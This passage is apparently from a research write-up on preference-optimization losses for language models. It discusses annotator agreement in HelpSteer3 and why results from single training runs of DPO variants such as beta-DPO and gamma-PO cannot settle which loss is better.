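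Targets close to 1 suited these data, perhaps because the annotators usually agreed on which response was better. Khorasani and colleagues checked how often one annotator agreed with the others when all the others preferred the same response. Agreement was 96.4 per cent when the others' average rating was weak and 100 per cent when it was stronger. A rating of "slightly better" on HelpSteer3 therefore usually reflects a small difference that nearly everyone notices, rather than a divided vote. A target of 0.75 would understate that agreement, though it might still be a reasonable way to encode a small difference in quality.

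The main results of these comparisons use one training run per method, and the researchers did not fully retune the competing methods. One of them, β-DPO, won only 8.7 per cent of comparisons on the 800 prompts while writing responses more than twice as long as DPO's, which suggests that its settings did not transfer. Another, γ-PO, won 47.3 per cent on the 400 prompts and 54.6 per cent on the 800 with the same small model. Without repeated training runs, leads of a few points, including those of the fixed margin, cannot show which loss is better.
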